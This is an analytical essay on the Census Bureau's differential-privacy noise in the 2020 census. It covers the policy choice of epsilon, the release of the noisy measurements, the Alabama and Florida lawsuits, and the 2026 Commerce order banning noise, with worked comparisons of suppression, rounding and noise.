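In August 2026, two months after the ban on noise took effect, Michael Hawes of the Census Bureau told a statistics conference that balancing accuracy and confidentiality is "inherently a policy decision." Nick Hart, head of the Data Foundation, a nonprofit that works on government data, agreed from the audience. He called epsilon "one of those masked decisions" that look technical but are about policy. Hart writes in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) that Bureau staff had long presented the choice as a technical one.

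The Bureau's documents only partly support this. The 2019 memorandum says the committee would "make policy decisions" about the system, and Abowd and colleagues write that setting the budget is, or should be, the job of policymakers. The Bureau was right to call these decisions policy, but career executives made them, choosing among options that technical staff had produced by searching for the smallest budget that met a target. Anyone who wanted a different balance had to argue about query shares and error metrics.

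The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) tries to separate the two kinds of choice. It leaves the acceptable level of risk to accountable policymakers and gives statisticians the job of reaching that level with the least loss of usefulness. The Data Foundation also lists "Who bears the risk, and who benefits?" as a policy question, and in the census, the answer depended largely on how the privacy-loss budget was divided. Moving the budget from blocks to tracts helped people who estimate populations and hurt people who use block data, such as the expert in the East Ramapo voting case. Statisticians could calculate the errors each division would cause, but they had no technical grounds for deciding that a third of the budget for people should go to separating tribal land from the rest of each state.

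## Why data users could not easily judge the costs

Planners, tribal officials and researchers outside the Census Bureau could not compare the noisy counts with the confidential ones, although the committee that set the privacy parameters could. The Bureau tried to make up for this with code, trial data and public briefings, and *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (2020) calls the Bureau's openness unprecedented. Yet most users could not find out whether the noise would change a decision they had to make.

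### The error in one town

Suppose the 2020 census reports 1,002 residents in a small town, and the mayor wants to know how much the added noise changed that figure. The Bureau knows but can't disclose it, because anyone who knew the noise could subtract it and recover the confidential count.

The mayor may also suspect that the census missed people. If the town's water accounts suggest about 1,040 residents, the gap of 38 could come from noise, missed households, bad water data or a mixture of these. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* notes that by 2023 the Bureau had published estimates of ordinary counting errors only for blocks and counties. The mayor therefore had no official estimate of the town's counting error to compare with the noise.

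Demonstration data came closer to what the mayor needed, since a town could use them to calculate the exact error in its population count. But that error came from one run of the algorithm on the town's 2010 residents. When the Bureau ran the final algorithm twice on the 2010 census, the correlation between the two sets of errors in town populations was 0.57, so the errors in one run explained only about a third of the variation in the other. Predictions of the 2020 errors would have been even less accurate, since the residents had changed too.

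The settings also kept changing. If a town found a large error in the April 2021 data, that error came from settings the Bureau replaced in June. Nobody outside the Bureau could try out the final settings before the real data came out.

Even with a perfect description of the noise, the mayor would not have known what to do. Suppose the errors for towns like this follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 people, and a state grant goes only to towns with at least 1,000 people. If the published count is 1,002, the chance that the census really counted fewer than 1,000 is about one in three. If post-processing also tends to add two people to such towns, the chance rises to one in two. Errors this small don't matter when deciding whether to build a library. Their effect depends on how close the town is to a cutoff, and the Bureau did not have a list of everyone's cutoffs.

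In July 2018 the Bureau published a notice asking users which data they relied on and why. Bouk and boyd, in *Democracy's Data Infrastructure*, point out that the notice did not tell users a massive change was coming. The Bureau's chief scientist announced the change on a blog a month later. Users replied that they needed all of the data, according to boyd and Sarathy's essay *Differential Perspectives* (2026, first published in 2022). This did not help engineers who had to decide which counts should be most accurate, but it was a reasonable answer from people who did not know they were negotiating over accuracy.

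### What each release was good for

| What the Bureau released | What a user could check | What stayed out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Whether the software did what the Bureau described | The error in any real count, since the input is confidential |
| Demonstration data | A town's population error in a trial run on 2010 data | Its error in 2020, and its exact error by race |
| Summary metrics | The average error for a type of place, such as small counties | The error in one particular place |
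| Webinars, handbooks and videos | How the method works | The effect on a local decision |
| Noisy measurements, from 2023 | The spread of the random noise in each measurement | What post-processing did to one particular count |

The first system whose code the Bureau released, the one it tested in 2018, had 62,572 lines of Python, according to *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020). A few specialists made good use of the Bureau's code, as in *Census TopDown*. But according to boyd and Sarathy, most users wanted to see what would happen to figures they already knew, rather than the code itself. The Bureau responded with demonstration data.

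The briefings had a similar problem. *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (Abdu, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) examines the Bureau's public documents and the responses to them. It finds that the Bureau had to write in technical language to get useful comments from computer scientists, and that this language shut out other experts. In July 2022 the National Congress of American Indians complained that the Bureau's consultations with it had been "at far too high literacy levels for a lay audience."

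At a workshop in December 2019, users showed that post-processing was producing serious biases, which led the Bureau to redesign that step. Abdu and colleagues count this as a gain in accountability, but they criticize the Bureau for steering the discussion toward epsilon, which was only one of the choices that mattered. Users had much less say over which harms the system should prevent or which counts should stay exact, and they often did not know which alternatives were feasible. The final settings support this criticism, since the Bureau raised epsilon but cut the budget for blocks.

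### The fight over the noisy measurements

Statisticians wanted the noisy measurements because an analyst who knows the variance of the noise can calculate a margin of error. Post-processing depends on the data, and no simple formula describes the error it leaves. In August 2021, 62 researchers, including Cynthia Dwork, asked the Bureau to publish the noisy measurements.

The Bureau had reasons to hesitate before publishing the noisy measurements. Redistricting relies on a single official set of figures, and boyd and Sarathy spoke to lawyers who dreaded a second set containing negative population counts. The measurements also included details the Bureau had never meant to publish. The noise protected each individual, but the figures might still have revealed the racial makeup of a particular prison or dormitory.

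Justin Phillips, a professor at Columbia University, requested the files under the Freedom of Information Act in July 2022 and sued that October, after the legal deadline for an answer had passed. In his complaint, *Justin H. Phillips v. United States Bureau of the Census*, he argued that the public did not know how much distortion post-processing had added, and that this distortion probably harmed racial minorities. The Bureau refused the request in December. It had deleted the file for the 2010 demonstration data. The 2020 measurements were in a format that mixed them with confidential information (Abowd 2023, *Noisy Measurements Are Important*), so staff had to write new software to extract them.

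The Bureau then changed course and announced in January 2023 that it would recreate the 2010 file. In March it promised the 2020 file too. Phillips dropped the suit in April in exchange for a firm deadline. The Bureau released the 2010 file that month, the 2020 redistricting file on June 15, and a much larger file for the next set of tables on October 23. By then, states had been using the redistricting data for about two years.

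Phillips asked the government to pay his legal fees, arguing that his suit had forced the release. In January 2024 the court turned him down, finding persuasive evidence that, well before he asked for the measurements, the Bureau had intended to publish them. A Bureau employee had raised the possibility at the 2019 workshop, though without committing to it. The suit probably got users a release date for data the Bureau would have published anyway.

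The files were hard to use because of their size. The official redistricting tables contain about 1.5 billion independent statistics, and the noisy measurements behind them contain about 16 billion. The next set of tables contains 8 billion, and the noisy measurements behind it contain 25 trillion. Abowd writes that this last file would not fit on the servers the Bureau uses to distribute data, even compressed.

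McCartan, Simko and Imai (2023), in *Making Differential Privacy Work for Census Data Users*, describe the work needed to use the redistricting file. Its documentation was about eight pages long. The meanings of its codes, such as 0 for male and 1 for female, appeared only in program files without explanations, and the researchers had to work out the order of the entries by experiment. Many areas in the file did not match those in ordinary census tables. To estimate a school district's population, an analyst had to add up the tracts wholly inside it, then the Bureau's custom block groups in the remaining area, and finally the leftover blocks.

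The file also had several answers to the same question. In an example from the paper, one measurement divides an area's residents into 1,050 non-Hispanic children, 204 Hispanic children, 10,050 non-Hispanic adults and 1,812 Hispanic adults. Adding the two Hispanic groups gives 2,016. Four other measurements for the same area also yield a Hispanic total, and each has its own noise. The best estimate gives more weight to the more precise ones:

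estimate = Σ(xᵢ / σᵢ²) / Σ(1 / σᵢ²),

where xᵢ is the total from one measurement and σᵢ² is the variance of its noise. If a second measurement gave 1,990 with twice the standard deviation, it would get a quarter of the weight of the first, and the two together would give about 2,011. This is ordinary statistics, but a county planner would have to repeat it for every figure. *Incompatibilities Between Current Practices in Statistical Data Analysis and Differential Privacy* (2023) judges that most analysts lack either the background or the computing power to make the corrections.

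Those who managed it found that the raw measurements were too noisy to use directly for small areas. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* combined all the relevant measurements for each block in the 2010 file. The population counts were still off by an average of 39.1 people, about eight times the error in the finished data. Counts of Hispanic and multiracial people were especially poor, because an analyst has to add up many noisy categories to get them, while non-Hispanic White residents form a single category.

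The results were fairly reassuring on Phillips's central worry. In the finished data, the average bias in the count of each racial group was close to zero for blocks and tracts. It was slightly larger for towns and precincts but rarely distinguishable from zero. However, opposite errors in different places can cancel out in an average, so a low average bias does not show that the data are accurate for any one town.

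For blocks, then, users could choose between nearly useless counts with a known margin of error and much more accurate counts without a known margin. For tracts, the raw and finished populations were about equally accurate, so a planner with the right skills could attach a margin of error to a tract's population.

Abowd, who had sat on the committee that set the parameters, argues that better-designed tables would have spared users this choice. The Bureau's later tables on detailed race groups and tribes have roughly one noisy measurement for each published figure, and nearly all of their 500 million statistics are those measurements, published with margins of error. The redistricting data could not work that way because the Bureau had already settled the tables with the states and required person-level records for its own software. Changing this for a future census would take years of negotiation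 with the people who draw the maps.

### What users had believed about the old figures

Before 2018, few users had asked about margins of error from disclosure avoidance, and boyd and Sarathy trace much of the anger to this. Their evidence comes from four years of fieldwork among people involved with the census, including 47 interviews on this subject. They also showed drafts to 54 people from different sides. They attribute a view to a group only if they have at least three examples and few or no counterexamples. The method is good for learning how people reasoned, but not for estimating how many users reasoned that way. Sarathy also worked on an open-source differential privacy project, so neither side would consider the essay's origins neutral.

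They found that many users had treated the published counts as exact records of people's answers. Some knew that the census missed people but assumed that the tables included every answer it did receive, unchanged. Many seemed unaware that the Bureau had been deliberately altering records since 1990. When officials explained that the 2010 figures also contained deliberate errors, some users felt that the Bureau was excusing its new method by criticizing data it had long asked them to trust.

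The Bureau's scientists were just as surprised. They had never thought of the published tables as the truth, and they expected users to welcome more information about the limits of the data. Each time an outside researcher measured the new system against the published 2010 figures, the scientists objected that those figures were themselves distorted, but users had nothing else to measure it against.

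This disagreement extended to research on redistricting. After Kenny, Kuriwaki and their coauthors reported in 2021 that noise could disrupt drawing districts, other academics replied that the comparison data were not the true counts. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues defended the comparison against boyd and Sarathy's version of this criticism in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (2022). They were right about total population, though the criticism has more force for counts by race. The criticism matters less to mapmakers than to statisticians, because mapmakers have to use whatever the Bureau publishes.

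boyd's later book, *Data Are Made, Not Found* (2026), tells the story of the 2020 census from inside the Bureau, drawing on observation of and interviews with hundreds of civil servants. In *1 month until new book!* (2026), a blog post about it, boyd writes that the legitimacy of high-stakes data comes from the social fabric around them and not from any property of the data. If so, even a perfect margin of error would not have settled the dispute. But the book is, in boyd's words, "a love letter to civil servants," and users who lost accuracy had complaints about the data that had nothing to do with social fabric. A reservation whose Native population disappeared from the trial figures was not suffering from a misunderstanding.

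### Explaining epsilon

People who answer the census also have an interest in the guarantee, and they are even less likely than planners to know what epsilon means. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that they learn very little from the words "differential privacy" without the value of epsilon.

*What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) tested ways to explain the protection that differential privacy offers. Each of 963 people received a hypothetical request for their data, along with one of several descriptions of the protection. Two of the descriptions stated the odds of an outcome with and without the person's data, and another gave examples of the noisy results the system might produce. The researchers then measured how well people understood the risk, how well they felt they understood it, and whether they felt able to decide.

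The odds worked better than the sample results or a standard description that left epsilon out. People told about epsilon were also more willing to share their data than those who read the standard description. Their willingness fell as the protection got weaker, which suggests they were responding to the number and not just to a more impressive explanation.

Describing the census this way would be harder. At the epsilon the Bureau published for data on people, a leaflet would have to state that a result with a 10 in 100 chance if you stay out could have a chance of almost 100 in 100 if you take part. That worst case is far too pessimistic. A fairer leaflet would give the chance that an attacker who knows everyone else's answers and accepts one false alarm in 100 would pick out your record, which is about 47 in 100. Few people could easily weigh that risk, and the experiment tested nothing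 like it.

Analysts can do reasonably well with epsilon if they have a suitable tool. *Measure-Observe-Remeasure* (2024) tested a tool that lets them spend part of a privacy budget, look at the results and then decide where to spend more. Participants got over half of the benefit available from dividing the budget well. They seemed to lose the rest more through trouble reading and reporting the results than through dividing the budget badly. Most census users could comment on the Bureau's settings, but they had no tool like this for trying out their own.

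### Whether openness cost the Bureau trust

Swapping distorted counts by race about as much as the new system did, but it drew little protest. Some officials concluded that openness had caused the damage, and boyd and Sarathy report that people inside the government began to wonder whether transparency was the weapon. Earlier history fits this view. Users complained about suppression in the 1970s and 1980s, when they could see the gaps in the tables, and stopped complaining after the Bureau switched to a method whose effects they could not see.

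But the two systems differed in more than openness. Users lost exact population counts for blocks in 2020, so they had a real loss to object to. The first demonstration data were also much worse than the final product, and many users never examined anything else. The Bureau was working amid a pandemic and a fight over whether to ask about citizenship. It had used differential privacy openly since 2008 in OnTheMap, a tool for viewing data on workers and employers, but OnTheMap gave users figures they had never had. *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* (2018) says the experience did surprisingly little to prepare the Bureau for 2020, when it would take exact counts away.

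Through secrecy, the Bureau also lost the trust and support of the people most likely to defend it. It held back the noisy measurements, so outside experts on differential privacy could not check what post-processing had done and would not fully endorse the system. Many privacy groups then stayed silent.

Openness probably lost the Bureau some trust, but much of that trust had depended on users not knowing how the Bureau altered the old tables. Openness also led to better data, because outsiders found the biases in the early versions. The experiment by Nanayakkara and colleagues is some evidence that frankness about a guarantee does not have to put people off, though its participants were giving up imaginary data and did not have to use the results for work such as planning a town's budget. The Bureau's earlier secrecy made its later openness more damaging, because the error rates for swapping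 were still confidential and users who wanted to compare the two systems could see only the new one's errors.

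## What the lawsuits decided

Two groups of plaintiffs asked federal courts to stop or undo the Census Bureau's use of differential privacy, and neither got a ruling on whether it is lawful. In 2021, judges in Alabama found most of the claims too speculative because the Bureau had not yet released the data. In 2026, judges in Florida dismissed the claim because the plaintiffs had sued more than four years after the data's release.

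### Alabama's suit

Alabama, Congressman Robert Aderholt and two voters sued the Census Bureau on March 10, 2021. They wanted the court to stop the Bureau from adding noise to the redistricting data and to make it deliver the data sooner.

The plaintiffs made three arguments against differential privacy. First, the Census Act entitles states to "tabulations of population" for redistricting, which the plaintiffs took to mean figures free of unlawful statistical manipulation. Second, they relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary agency decisions. Third, the congressman and the voters argued that noise would dilute their votes, violating their constitutional right to equal protection. The injuries the plaintiffs alleged were inaccurate districts, weaker votes and misdirected federal money. The Brennan Center lists a supporting brief from Jane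 Bambauer, a professor, and another from a group of other states.

The plaintiffs brought the Census Act claim under section 209 of a 1997 spending law. Congress passed the section out of concern about statistical sampling, but it covers any unlawful "statistical method," including procedures that add or subtract people through statistical inference. Adding noise fits that description poorly, because inference estimates something unknown, whereas noise disguises a number the Bureau already has. Post-processing fits better because it estimates counts from noisy figures. The State of Alabama's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Their Request for the Appointment* (2021) argued that the Bureau's process does use inference. According to Justia's *The State of Alabama et al v. United States Department of Commerce* (2021), a judge found the allegation sufficient to request the three-judge court that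 section 209 requires. The three judges later called it "somewhat unclear" whether the case belonged before them and did not settle the point.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021), issued on June 29, disposed of the claims as follows:

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noise violates the Census Act (the state) | Dismissed for good | Section 209 does not let states sue |
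| Noise violates the Census Act (congressman and voters) | Dismissed, free to refile | No standing, not ripe |
| Noise violates equal protection (congressman and voters) | Dismissed, free to refile | No standing, not ripe |
| Adopting differential privacy was unlawful (administrative law) | Dismissed, free to refile | No standing |
| The Bureau adopted it by an improper process (administrative law) | Survived, but no injunction | The plaintiffs had waited too long to claim an emergency |
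| The data were late | Mostly survived, but no injunction | The plaintiffs could work with a mid-August release |
| Order the Bureau to meet the March 31 deadline | Dismissed for good | The date had passed |

A plaintiff has standing if the defendant caused them a real injury that a court ruling would probably fix. A claim is ripe if it does not depend on future events that may never happen. When the judges ruled, the redistricting data were still six weeks from release, and the Bureau had set the final privacy-loss budget only 20 days earlier. The judges wrote that nobody could yet tell whether the plaintiffs' votes would carry less, more or the same weight. They noted that Alabama's own expert, Michael Barber, had found that small populations grew in the demonstration data.

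The judges also doubted that Alabama could blame the Bureau for its problems, because the state constitution lets the legislature run its own count if the federal census is unsatisfactory, and the state had chosen not to.

The plaintiffs' surviving claim against differential privacy was that the Bureau had broken rules of administrative procedure when it announced the method in September 2017 and put it into its operational plan in December 2018. The judges accepted that this was a concrete injury. But the plaintiffs had waited about 42 months after the announcement and 27 months after the plan, which made it hard to argue that they needed an emergency order.

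One judge wrote separately to complain that the plaintiffs kept changing their argument. *Memorandum Opinion* (Newsom, 2021) recounts that they first insisted epsilon was "immaterial" because any noise was unlawful, which allowed them to sue before the Bureau had set epsilon. The government answered that, in that case, they could have sued in 2018. The plaintiffs then said they could not have known they would be harmed until November 2020, when the Bureau announced which counts it would leave exact.

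Newsom was right that they could not hold both positions. Their second position fit the facts better, because the harm did depend on the settings. In tests, the final settings cut the largest error in any Alabama congressional district by about two-thirds.

The day after the ruling, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, told NPR (2021) that the state would decide what to do once it had analyzed the August data. On September 9, the court granted the plaintiffs' own motion to dismiss the case, according to the American Redistricting Project, so accounts that say Alabama dropped the case and accounts that say the court dismissed it are both correct. Democracy Docket's *Alabama Census Data Challenge* also records a voluntary dismissal that day, and Loyola Law School's *Alabama v. U.S. Dep't of Commerce II (Raimondo)* (2021) adds that it was without prejudice, so the plaintiffs could have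 sued again.

Alabama dropped its lawsuit four weeks after it received the data, while its procedural claim was still pending. It may have found the data good enough or been unable to prove that they weren't.

### The Florida suit

The University of South Florida College Republicans, the Pinellas County Young Republicans and the presidents of both groups sued on September 15, 2025, with lawyers from America First Legal. Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* describes a challenge to differential privacy and to the Bureau's use of imputation, a statistical method, to fill in missing answers for people in group quarters. Byron Donalds, a Florida congressman, joined the suit in November.

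A three-judge court dismissed the lawsuit on February 3, 2026. The judges applied a four-year time limit that began no later than August 12, 2021, the day the redistricting data came out. The plaintiffs had missed the deadline by 34 days. They had not argued that a longer limit applied, but the judges let them file a new complaint.

The new complaint, filed two weeks later, left out differential privacy. It challenged whole-person imputation, which the Bureau used to add 10.9 million people it could not get information about directly, or 3.4 percent of the national count. The plaintiffs said the census had undercounted Florida by 3.48 percent and that the state had missed another House seat by 171,561 people.

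Differential privacy could not have deprived Florida of that seat. House seats depend on the state totals, which the Bureau published without noise on April 26, 2021, six weeks before it chose the final epsilon. Noise could only change the published counts for places within Florida.

The judges dismissed the new complaint two to one on July 7, 2026. Their opinion is in the appendix to the University of South Florida College Republicans' *Jurisdictional Statement*, which opened the appeal. The majority found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, for two main reasons. First, they had not plausibly shown that imputation caused the undercount. The Bureau had imputed 3.6 percent of Florida's population, slightly more than the national average, so removing imputed people would probably have made Florida look smaller relative to other states. Second, a ruling was unlikely to help the plaintiffs,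 because 44 states had redrawn their congressional districts since the census and the country had held two federal elections.

The majority added that the suit would have been too late anyway. This time, the plaintiffs argued for the general six-year limit for suits against the United States. The majority held that the four-year limit for claims under newer laws took precedence, but Judge Merryday disagreed.

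Appeals under section 209 go straight to the Supreme Court, where this one is No. 26-205. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Department of Justice asks the justices to uphold the dismissal on grounds of standing and timing. The motion came four months after the Department of Commerce banned noise, so the administration was still defending the 2020 census against this suit after abandoning the method. The plaintiffs reply that they want the Bureau to count the people it missed as well as subtract the people it imputed. The docket, the U.S. Supreme Court's *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026), shows that the case went to the justices for their conference of November 13, and it still listed no decision in late November.

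The appeal concerns imputation, so it will not settle whether differential privacy is lawful. But it could change who may challenge a census method and how long they have to do it.

### Too early, then too late

The University of South Florida College Republicans cite the Alabama ruling to argue that people who sue before the data come out cannot show an injury. If they wait for proof, the group argues, states will have drawn their maps and held elections, and a court will say it can no longer help. Merryday, dissenting, calls this "a legal and temporal trap" that might leave plaintiffs only weeks to sue.

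Differential privacy did create this trap, but a less severe version of it. Potential plaintiffs could use demonstration data to start estimating the errors as soon as the real data came out. Even under the four-year limit, anyone who waited for the noisy measurements in June 2023 still had about two years to sue.

By June 2023, however, voters had elected one Congress from the new districts. The Florida majority treated the elections as a serious obstacle to a remedy, though it said it was not ruling out every remedy after a first election.

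A plaintiff who objected to the noise could have proposed a more practical remedy. The Florida plaintiffs wanted the Bureau to account for 18.8 million people by contacting them directly, which the majority thought close to impossible so many years later. The Bureau could remove the noise without finding anybody, because it still has the counts from before the noise was added. But it would need another way to protect confidentiality, and new figures could still disrupt existing maps.

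Congress allowed lawsuits over the 2000 census before the count began. In section 209, it declared the census plan final and reviewable in court, and in 1999 the Supreme Court decided a challenge to the plan's use of sampling. Congress made no such declaration for 2020, and the Alabama judges only assumed, for the sake of argument, that the Bureau's 2017 and 2018 announcements were final decisions.

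### Proving harm from random error

The plaintiffs in the 1999 case had another advantage because they could show that a particular state was expected to lose a House seat. Nobody could predict who would lose out because of random noise.

Suppose a state draws all its congressional districts to have the same published population, P. If noise added e people to a district's count, its real population is P − e. Each vote there counts for more than it should, by a proportion of about

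e / P.

If noise removed people from the count, the error e is negative and each vote counts for less. When positive and negative errors are equally likely, the chance that a given voter was harmed is at most 50%. Plaintiffs in civil cases generally have to prove that their claims are more likely true than not.

The harm is also tiny at this scale. In the final tests, the largest error for Alabama was 163 people in a district of about 700,000, which changes the weight of a vote by roughly 0.02 percent.

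Yet if noise changed any district's count, it certainly diluted somebody's vote. The state's total is exact, so the errors in its districts must add up to zero. If one district appears 163 people larger than it is, the others together appear 163 people smaller. At least one of them therefore has more people than its count shows, and each vote there carries less weight. Nobody can tell from the published data whose votes were diluted.

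The confidential counts would show how the noise changed the published data, but plaintiffs probably couldn't get them. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama quoted an earlier Supreme Court statement that Congress meant to prevent all disclosure of people's raw census data. The law that led the Bureau to add noise would therefore also keep plaintiffs from proving the noise's effects.

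A plaintiff could offer probabilities instead. With the noisy measurements, a statistician could estimate the chance that noise had pushed a town below a funding cutoff. But judges would have to accept a probability as an injury and interpret it correctly. Merryday, who wanted a full hearing on the statistics, misread some of them in his dissent. The Bureau's survey put Florida's undercount between 1.98 and 4.98 percent, with 90 percent confidence. He treated every figure in that range as equally likely, but figures near the middle fit the survey better than those near the ends.

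Bias is easier to prove than random error because it skews results in one direction. The remaining bias against racially mixed precincts was probably too small to win a case. Small tribal areas had a stronger case, with much larger errors and federal funding at stake, but no tribe was a plaintiff in either suit.

### Were these just weak cases?

One could blame the plaintiffs for these defeats instead of the law. Alabama sued under a statute that does not let states sue, waited years to ask for an emergency order, and reversed its position on whether epsilon mattered. It then abandoned a claim the court had allowed to continue. The Florida plaintiffs missed a four-year deadline and dropped their challenge to differential privacy when they got a second chance. Neither group identified a community that had lost money because of noise.

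This explanation works well for Florida, where the plaintiffs could have sued at any time in the four years after the data came out, and the House seat they cared most about had nothing to do with noise. It is less convincing for Alabama, where a better argument would not have given the congressman and the voters standing in June 2021, because the data that might harm them did not exist yet.

A tribe with a small reservation would have had a much better chance than either group if it had sued soon after August 2021 and pointed to a funding formula and evidence of bias. It would still have had to estimate its loss without seeing the original count. Justin Phillips avoided that problem by suing for the noisy measurements, because a person who requests government records does not have to prove harm.

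## The 2026 ban on statistical noise

On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce, the Census Bureau's parent department, banned noise from everything the Bureau publishes. The ban, Department Administrative Order 216-26, took effect the same day. The courts had never stopped the Bureau from using noise. The order responds to real complaints about the 2020 census, and people in small places had complained most about the noise. But the methods the order still allows work mainly by removing detail about those places.

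### What the order requires

The order covers all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which measures the country's economic output. It exempts data that the agencies share with each other or with the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It also exempts work for paying clients that uses no confidential data.

The Department of Commerce sorts disclosure avoidance into three categories. Noise infusion means changing a dataset "by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries," and it "shall not be used for any statistical product." For every product, the agencies must prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, such as by rounding, grouping or giving ranges. They may use suppression, which means withholding values, only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy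 or usability.

The order does not override any statute, so Title 13 still forbids the Bureau from publishing anything that identifies a person's answers. Before each release, the agency's director and the department's lawyers must work out which laws apply to it. According to the order, the confidentiality laws for the two agencies require different levels of protection.

The department did not ask for public comment and was not required to, because these orders are internal directives. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls this way of overriding statistical agencies unprecedented, as far as its authors know. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, the department developed the policy with technical guidance from the Bureau.

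Both agencies had been planning to use noise. A Census Bureau working group on the 2030 census had compared ten methods, including rounding, suppression and three kinds of swapping. *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* reports that the group agreed noise with a formal guarantee was the best way to protect total population counts. BEA had researched noise and "was poised to go that route."

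### How the Bureau reads it

The Bureau bans swapping because swapping changes the values in confidential records, even though the method adds no random numbers and does not appear in the order. The Bureau also bans synthetic data as the final protection for a published product, but staff may still use it to fill in missing answers or test software.

Probabilistic rounding is still allowed. For example, a count of 22 could have a 60 percent chance of becoming 20 and a 40 percent chance of becoming 25, so that it averages 22. This amounts to adding a random number to the count, so it seems to meet the order's definition of noise. Hart reports that a Bureau committee must approve each use and that the method is barred from the 2030 census.

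The Bureau is not revising products it has already published, so the 2020 counts and the population estimates based on them still contain noise. About a dozen states that supply unemployment insurance records require noise in their agreements with the Bureau, so it will keep adding noise to the job statistics it builds from those records until it renegotiates the agreements. Working papers and conference talks are exempt if they carry a disclaimer that the views are the author's own.

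### The case for the ban

George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, told a statistics conference in August 2026 that the order means the Bureau will "disseminate more or less what it's collected." On this view, anyone who looks up a town's population should find either the number the Bureau counted or an obvious loss of detail, never a randomly changed number.

Officials also argued that users can see what coarsening and suppression do. A planner who reads "20 to 29 children" knows how much information is missing. Supporters find the older methods easier to understand, according to Brookings' *What's the noise?* (2026). The officials' argument is strong against swapping, because the swap rates were secret, but weaker against differential privacy, because the Bureau published how much noise it added, though not how much the noise changed any particular count.

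A third argument concerns trust. Kristen Eichamer, a department spokesperson, said that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion," including where no law required it, had "ultimately undermined confidence in the department's products." Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, an NPR story, reports that Eichamer gave no examples when asked. But many census users were angry after 2018, which lends her claim some support.

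Finally, officials said that the balance between accuracy and confidentiality is a policy choice that people who answer to the public should make. Career executives had made that choice in 2021 when they set epsilon.

BEA now groups and rounds some of its figures, and it reports that this lets it publish more data while still protecting the companies that answer its surveys. This is the best practical evidence for the order so far, but the gain seems to be over BEA's previous method rather than over the noise it had been about to adopt.

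### The objections

Five organizations of demographers, statisticians and data users jointly protested the order in the Population Association of America's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). They predicted that the order would lead to less privacy, less usable data or both. They asked the Commerce Department to withdraw it or, failing that, to publish a plan and take public comments before changing any data. Narrowing the order to a few products would not satisfy them, because they also objected to the department making the decision in private.

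Senator Elizabeth Warren asked about the ban in an August 6 letter that mainly concerned changes to inflation statistics (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She wanted to know which experts the department had consulted, how many data series would disappear, and what analysis it had done of the effects on the 2030 census.

*How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that at least three speakers at the August conference accepted that officials may put accuracy first but denied that this justified banning a method. This is a good objection because, if noise gives more accurate figures than rounding for some table, the order forces the Bureau to publish the less accurate version, which defeats the order's stated purpose. The Bureau officials on the panel gave anecdotes but no research to show that the ban would improve accuracy.

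The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) reports that some critics of the 2020 method also dislike the ban. Many of them had been content with swapping, which the Bureau now considers banned along with differential privacy. The tribes had asked for exact counts for each tribal area, but the order might give them exact counts for large reservations and nothing usable for small ones.

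### How the permitted methods shift the costs

Suppose three census tracts have 3, 22 and 45 young children, and the Bureau also publishes the total of 70. It decides that 3 is too small to publish and leaves that cell blank. Anyone can recover it:

70 − 22 − 45 = 3.

The Bureau therefore has to hide a second tract's count. If it hides the 22, a reader knows only that the two hidden counts add up to 25. The Bureau withholds the 22, which was safe to publish, only because it is next to a smaller count.

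This protection weakens if readers know that the Bureau hides counts below 5. A sum of 25 alone allows 26 possible values for the first tract, from 0 to 25. Readers who know the rule can infer that one of the two counts is below 5, which leaves only ten values, 0 to 4 and 21 to 25. Anyone familiar with the area can probably tell which tract is the small one.

The losses grow in larger tables. If the table also divides each tract's children into boys and girls, with totals for each tract and each sex, hiding one cell means hiding at least three others. Census tables have many such totals, for blocks within tracts and tracts within counties.

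The Bureau could instead merge the two small tracts and publish 25 for the pair. A reader would learn exactly the same thing from that table as from one with both cells left blank. Under the order, though, merging counts as coarsening, the preferred method, while leaving the cells blank counts as suppression, the last resort.

Rounding keeps a figure for every tract. When the Bureau rounds to the nearest 5, the error is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. If these are equally likely, their standard deviation is about 1.4, the same as for Laplace noise with an epsilon of 1. The advantage of rounding for a single count is that the error never exceeds 2, while the noise exceeds 2 about 14 percent of the time.

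The results differ more when a user adds up many areas. Independent errors that average zero partly cancel, so for n areas the error in the total is typically about

1.4 × √n.

But if every area has a similar small count, rounding pushes them all in the same direction and the error grows in proportion to n. The table compares the methods for 100 tracts, before any post-processing of the noise:

| Method | What a count of 3 becomes | Typical error in the total, tracts of varied sizes | Published total if every tract has 2 children (true total 200) |
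|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest 5 | 5 | 14 | 0 |
| Probabilistic rounding to a multiple of 5 | 5 or 0 | 20 | 200, give or take 24 |
| Laplace noise, epsilon 1 | 1 to 5, about 86% of the time | 14 | 200, give or take 14 |
| Laplace noise, epsilon 0.5 | 1 to 5, about 63% of the time | 28 | 200, give or take 28 |

APDU's claim that newer methods are often more accurate than rounding is therefore right for small groups spread thinly over many places, such as the members of a tribe who live off its reservation. For tracts of varied sizes, rounding is at least as accurate as moderate noise. The comparison also makes noise look slightly more accurate than it was in 2020, because it leaves out the biases created by the Bureau's post-processing.

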